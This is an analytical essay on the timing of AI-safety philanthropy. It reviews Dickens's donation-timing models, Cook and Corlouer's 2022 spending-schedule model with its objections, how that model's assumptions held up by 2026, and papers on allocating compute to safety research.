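Michael Dickens had to decide when to give away money he had put in a donor-advised fund while working at a technology startup. Early gifts can compound, while late gifts benefit from better information. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) starts from the intuition that a donor who can't tell which effect is stronger might as well give the same amount every year until the singularity, by which Dickens means the point after which his money no longer matters.

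If he knew the date of the singularity, he would spread his donations evenly over the years remaining, giving 20% of his starting wealth a year if it were five years away and 10% if it were ten. If the two dates are equally likely, he gives half his budget to each plan. He then donates 15% of his starting wealth in each of the first five years and, if the singularity hasn't come, 5% in each of the next five. With a full forecast, he divides his budget among plans for every possible year in proportion to each year's probability.

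With a median forecast of seven years until the singularity, he should give around 20% of his starting wealth in the first year and less in each later one. That is more than the 14% a year he would give if he knew the singularity was exactly seven years away. If it were equally likely to come in four years or ten, the average wait would still be seven years, but the plans for those two dates would call for giving 25% and 10% a year, which average 17.5%. Uncertainty about the date therefore raises early giving. He recommends recalculating before each donation, because a year without a singularity changes the forecast.

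Dickens left investment returns out of the model. In the comments, one reader called this a key omission, because funds that bet on AI had done so well that 50% to 100% a year seemed reasonable to expect. The reader also suggested that AI and its supply chains are about 3% of the world's capital today and might become most of it, which would multiply an investment about 30-fold in a decade. That is 41% a year, somewhat below the reader's first estimate. Dickens, who assumes 5% after inflation, replied that five good years are no reason to expect more, and that shares that do especially well over three to five years have tended to lag the market afterwards.

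Neither side mentioned that higher returns would raise early giving in a model of this kind. If a funder makes equal yearly gifts over a known seven years, each gift is 14.3% of the starting fund without growth, 16.5% with returns of 5% and 42% with returns of 70%, because later growth funds the later gifts. In the two-period formula, higher returns lead the funder to save more. The results differ because Dickens wants equal amounts to protect against his own ignorance, while the two-period funder wants as much research as possible and will accept very unequal spending across years to get it.

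An older model of his gives much lower spending rates. In that model, described earlier, donors choose once a decade how much to spend on research before an unknown deadline. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) assumes a single donor standing in for everyone, research that money can buy instantly at any scale, and skewed probability distributions for both the arrival date of advanced AI and the amount of research needed. With a median arrival date of 2050, spending peaks at about 3% a year. With a median of a hundred years, the donor spends nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. Even with a median of ten years, she spends only 5% a year in the first decade, and 1% to 2% a year after that if advanced AI still hasn't arrived.

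The gap between 5% and 20% comes mainly from how leftover money is valued. In 2026 Dickens treated it as worthless after the singularity. In his 2021 model, a good outcome was worth the logarithm of the donor's remaining money, and extinction was worth zero. One reader found it odd that the donor could spend only on AI safety before the singularity and on anything afterwards, and preferred an earlier draft in which leftover money had no value. Dickens replied that he wanted a model he could solve, to answer the narrow question of whether timelines matter at all.

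The 2021 figures are also fragile because the trade-off between survival and savings depends on the unit of money. Suppose the donor has $1 billion left and could give up a tenth of it to make survival more likely. Measured in millions, the logarithm of her fund is 6.9, and the gift is worthwhile if it multiplies the chance of survival by at least 1.015. Measured in dollars, the logarithm is 20.7, and multiplying the chance by 1.005 is enough. Shorter timelines still mean faster spending whichever unit she picks, which was the claim Dickens set out to test.

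### Cook and Corlouer's model

The most detailed schedule is Cook and Corlouer's, from October 2022. In their model, a single funder controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk and divides each year's spending between research and influence over AI developers, through anything from personal connections to legislation. The model tracks three stocks over time.

The first equation is for money, M. It grows at a rate r and shrinks by whatever the funder spends on research, x_R, and influence, x_I:

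change in M = r × M − x_R − x_I

The rate starts at 20% a year and declines toward 8.5%. Research, R, comes next:

change in R = x_R^0.3 × R^a + λ_R × R

The 0.3 plays the same role as n in the two-period formula. With money in millions, spending $100 million in a year adds 4 units of research, and spending $200 million adds 4.9. The exponent a determines whether past research makes new research cheaper or more expensive, and the two set it to zero. The last term is the rate at which research goes stale, 3% a year in their standard case.

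Influence, I, works in a similar way but gets harder to buy:

change in I = x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 × c + λ_I × I

Here c is the influence that a given amount of spending buys, compared with 2015. They put it at 90% in 2017 and 60% in 2022, with an eventual floor of 2%, because more people will compete for the attention of AI developers. Existing influence also loses about a quarter of its value each year, for a half-life of 2.8 years. (The published equation has a minus sign before the last term. That must be a slip, since λ_I is already negative and influence would otherwise grow by itself.)

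Research and influence combine into preparedness, S, with a weight of 0.6 on research and 0.4 on influence. Plenty of one only partly makes up for a lack of the other. Preparedness then determines Q, the chance that things go well if advanced AI arrives in that year:

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S0)))

This is an S-shaped curve, where S0 is the preparedness at which the chance is 50% and l sets how steep the curve is. In the medium case, the chance would be 10% if advanced AI arrived immediately, and l is 0.1, so the funder needs 22 more units of preparedness for a 50% chance. She needs about 5.5 units in the easy case and about 64 in the hard case. Near the bottom of the curve, each unit adds little, but more than the one before. In the medium case, a unit adds 0.9 percentage points at the start and 2.5 points near the middle.

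The funder wants to maximize the overall chance of success. For each future year, she multiplies the probability that advanced AI arrives then by Q for that year, discounts the result by 2% a year for other catastrophes that would make the work useless, and adds up the results. A computer searches for the spending plan with the highest total. The search may not find the best plan, so the best plan's gains are at least as large as those reported.

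### What they recommended

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their money a year. In their model, the best rate for 2022 to 2030 ranged from about 5% to 35%. The table shows these approximate rates for three median dates of arrival, with each rate followed by the gain in the funder's total score over a plan that always spends 4% a year, half on research and half on influence.

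| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year, 37.6% better | 18% a year, 18.4% better | 15% a year, 11.8% better |
| Medium | 30% a year, 39.3% better | 12% a year, 14.9% better | 10% a year, 12.0% better |
| Hard | 35% a year, 12.3% better | 8% a year, 5.85% better | 5% a year, 1.55% better |

The hard row shows the effect of the S-shaped curve. A funder who expects advanced AI in 2050 and is far from the steep part of the curve should let her money grow until she can afford to reach it. If she expects advanced AI in 2030, she doesn't have time for that, so she spends 35% a year. In either case, she gains little over the 4% plan.

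The percentages are relative gains. With the standard inputs, the total score, which is roughly the chance of success, is 0.317, so a 15% improvement is about four percentage points. The post's summary also claims gains of 15% to 50% over the community's projected rate of spending, but the table doesn't support either end of that range.

Roughly half of the recommended spending goes to influence, which leaves about 2.5% to 17% of the budget a year for research. Influence also accounts for part of the urgency to spend, because it gets more expensive and fades quickly. When Cook and Corlouer treated research and influence as perfect substitutes, nearly all the money went to research.

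The results also depend on the size of the starting fund, which was $4 billion. With half as much money, the score falls from 0.317 to 0.219. With ten times as much, it rises to 0.668, and the best plan spends at a much higher rate, because a rich funder can head straight for the steep part of the curve without saving first, as a poor one must. Adding 10% to the original fund raises the score by 0.015, or about $270 million for each percentage point of success.

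A warning period shortly before advanced AI arrives improves the score more than most changes to the schedule. The score is 36% higher than with no warning if funders can spend 10% of their money during a six-month warning, and 56% higher if they can spend 20% during a year's warning. Oddly, expecting a warning leads funders to spend more beforehand. Cook and Corlouer suspected that a warning works like extra starting money, bringing the steep part of the curve within reach.

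They were also puzzled that spending should be faster when research gets harder as it accumulates than when its price stays constant. In this case, research gets harder because everyone has to wait for a few key advances. Spending should also be faster when research gets easier, which surprised them less. They left the puzzle for later work.

### Objections to the model

Trammell posted several pages of comments on the work after what he called a quick skim. He thought the approach was largely right for someone who could allocate the whole field's budget, but he found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. He encouraged others to start from the model and check every detail.

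One mistake concerns the warning period. Cook and Corlouer expected money to have little effect in those months, so they lowered the research exponent from 0.3 to 0.05. Because the exponents differ, the comparison with ordinary times again depends on the unit of money. Spending 10% of $4 billion in half a year is a rate of $800 million a year. If money is measured in millions of dollars, this spending is 19% as productive as it would be in ordinary times. In thousands it is 3% as productive, and in billions it is slightly more productive.

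Cook replied that the main results assumed no spending after the warning, so the error doesn't affect them. He pointed out that, with money measured in millions, the lower exponent at least worked in the intended direction. He said that a future version would keep one exponent and multiply it by a separate factor. The objection therefore doesn't change the 5% to 35% range, but there is little reason to trust the gains of 36% and 56%.

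Trammell also questioned the assumption of a single funder. When several funders respond to one another, the problem becomes a game like the one in his own work, and the calculation quickly gets too hard to solve. Cook thought the simplification was good enough for AI risk because funders there share a goal. That is harder to believe now than it was in 2022, because thousands of Anthropic employees are about to become donors.

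Another reader was attracted by the headline gain of 5% to 35% for the whole community just from spending faster. But funding much weaker projects sounded like a terrible idea, so the reader concluded that some part of the model had to be wrong. A further comment suggested that the problem might be the model's assumption that an extra dollar always adds something, since in practice the extra projects might achieve nothing or do harm. The reader agreed and mentioned the risk of a reputation for wasting money. Funders might also have already paid for every project they thought worthwhile, in which case they would need new projects before they could spend more.

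In a second version of the model, the funder builds up a stock of skills, people and trust, which grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. She can use up some of it on work that helps immediately but loses about two-fifths of its value each year. The best plan uses at most about 3% of the stock a year if the median date for advanced AI is 2040 or 2050, and 5% to 10% if it is 2030. In every case, effort peaks after the single most likely arrival year. Readers found this result the strangest, and one asked whether it was absurd enough to count against the model.

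Cook and Corlouer explained in the post why spending can peak after the year in which advanced AI is most likely to arrive. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the stock grows faster than the probability of arrival declines from one year to the next. Their forecasts also make the result less strange, because they used a long-tailed curve whose most likely year comes well before the median. With a 50% chance of arrival by 2040 and 75% by 2060, the most likely year is about 2027, and the chance of arrival before then is only about 13%. A funder whose spending peaks after 2027 is preparing for the other 87%. The same curve gives very little chance to the first few years, though, and Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that a higher chance there would call for more spending at the start.

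The inputs are a more serious weakness than any single result. The model has about 40, many of them quick guesses, such as the 2% discount rate. One source consulted for that rate, a combination of forecasts, put the chance of a global catastrophe this century at 18%, or about 0.25% a year. A rate of 2% a year implies a 79% chance by 2100. The rate was meant to cover unknown dangers too, but a reader thought it much too high. A lower rate would mean less spending now.

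In November 2022, at a reader's request, Cook let nearly all the inputs vary at once. The best fixed rate was then 4% to 6% a year, and the best plan with one change of pace was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He warned that he had run few samples and that the results might shift with more. Still, these rates are far below 35%, and the low end of the fixed-rate range, 4%, is the rate the table uses as its example of spending too slowly. The exercise supports spending faster than the 3% or less of 2022, but not much faster.

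Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest omission was research that other people pay for. They considered two ways to extend the equations to include it but liked neither. They argued roughly that a funder can ignore outside research if there is little of it, and that the funder's schedule hardly matters if there is a great deal. This leaves out the cases in between, where outside research duplicates the funder's research or makes it more useful.

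### How the 2022 assumptions have aged

The timelines have changed most. The shortest case in the table had a median of 2030, and the medium case was close to the public forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose median in October 2022 was 2040. Some of the forecasts described earlier now put a comparable milestone in 2027. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, calculated how much a funder gains by correcting her timeline. A funder who is nearly certain of the medium timeline, then learns that the short one is right and changes her plan, raises her score by 40%. One who makes the opposite correction gains 20%. Overestimating the time left is the worse mistake, because money left over at the end can't buy anything that helps.

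The money has changed almost as much. Roughly half of the model's $4 billion was the share of the FTX fortune that Cook and Corlouer expected to go to AI safety. Estimates from 2026 are 10 to 25 times that total. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that the next $40 billion a year depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. If that money arrives, the field will receive ten times the model's starting fund every year.

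No plan in the 2022 model involves anything like that, and all growth there comes from money the funder already has. Cook and Corlouer tried adding a steady flow from new donors and doubted that it would change their advice much, but a flow this large would. With their exponent of 0.3, when the field spends ten times as much in a year, the next dollar achieves a fifth of what it did before. So a funder who holds money now should spend it before the flow arrives, much faster than the table suggests.

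By the same measure, the field still spends slowly, at about $1 billion a year out of $40 billion to $100 billion, or 1% to 2.5%. Limits on selling shares explain part of the low rate.

The main model's assumption that money grows smoothly also looks less realistic now. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted had asked Claude, which estimated 10%, though that person would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the large existing donors are also heavily invested in AI. A 10% chance of losing 80% reduces expected value by only 8%, but a crash would probably come with slower AI progress, leaving funders with a fifth of the money and more years to cover. One commenter replied that funding might matter much less in such a world.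 The 2022 model can't represent this link because it treats the growth of money and the date of arrival as independent.

The model's most important assumption for this subject is that AI systems can help with research only during the warning period, when they raise the return on money spent. Before that, an hour of research costs the same in every year. Cook and Corlouer recognized that AI tools could speed up research and that research could be modeled as getting cheaper, but they didn't expect leaving this out to have a large effect. By 2026, AI agents were working on well-defined alignment problems for a few dollars an hour, although there was no sign of the warning period.

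Adding the falling price of labor would change the schedule less than the size of the fall suggests, because the exponent is low. At 0.3, a tenfold fall in price produces only about twice as much research for the same money. A schedule that saves most of the budget would also need a higher exponent, and justifying one would require evidence that returns diminish more slowly for spending on AI labor than for spending on hiring.

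### Models with AI research labor

Two papers from autumn 2026 address when to do safety research as AI systems become more capable. Both plan how AI developers should use computing power, not how donors should schedule their spending. Developers can't store computing time, so the papers have no equivalent of investment returns or of the risk that a grant gets stuck in a foundation. This isolates the question of whether research itself is better done early or late.

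*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers when a developer with a 12-month lead over its rivals should use that lead to pause. During the pause, the developer moves its research computing to safety, so safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. Knowledge from an early pause protects more of the later development, but it has longer to go out of date before the most dangerous models appear. Waiting is better only if both stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge would have faded by the time it was needed. A threefold rise in research productivity over the period doesn't change the best starting date.

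The three-year example supports the same conclusion. Without investment growth or the risk that money never reaches research, a threefold gain in productivity, a late hour worth a fifth of an early one and a 70% chance of still having time multiply to 0.42. This is below 1, so the work should happen now. With a tenfold gain, the product is 1.4 and waiting is better. The paper leaves out the time a developer needs to start using new models in research and the chance that safety work speeds up capabilities. Including the delay would further weaken the case for waiting.

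*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that does safety research with computing diverted from its customers. In the model, a stock of safety knowledge lowers the risk of catastrophe. At the paper's baseline budget, timing this research correctly achieves nearly all of the gain available from the joint rules that the paper tests.

If *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is right, the prospect of better AI researchers later is not in itself a reason to wait, even for a developer that can switch its computing to safety whenever it likes. Unlike the developer, a donor can grow her savings, but she has to persuade someone to sell her the computing. In the two-period formula, the growth of her savings matters only if diminishing returns are weak, while having to buy computing reduces her result by the same share at any scale.
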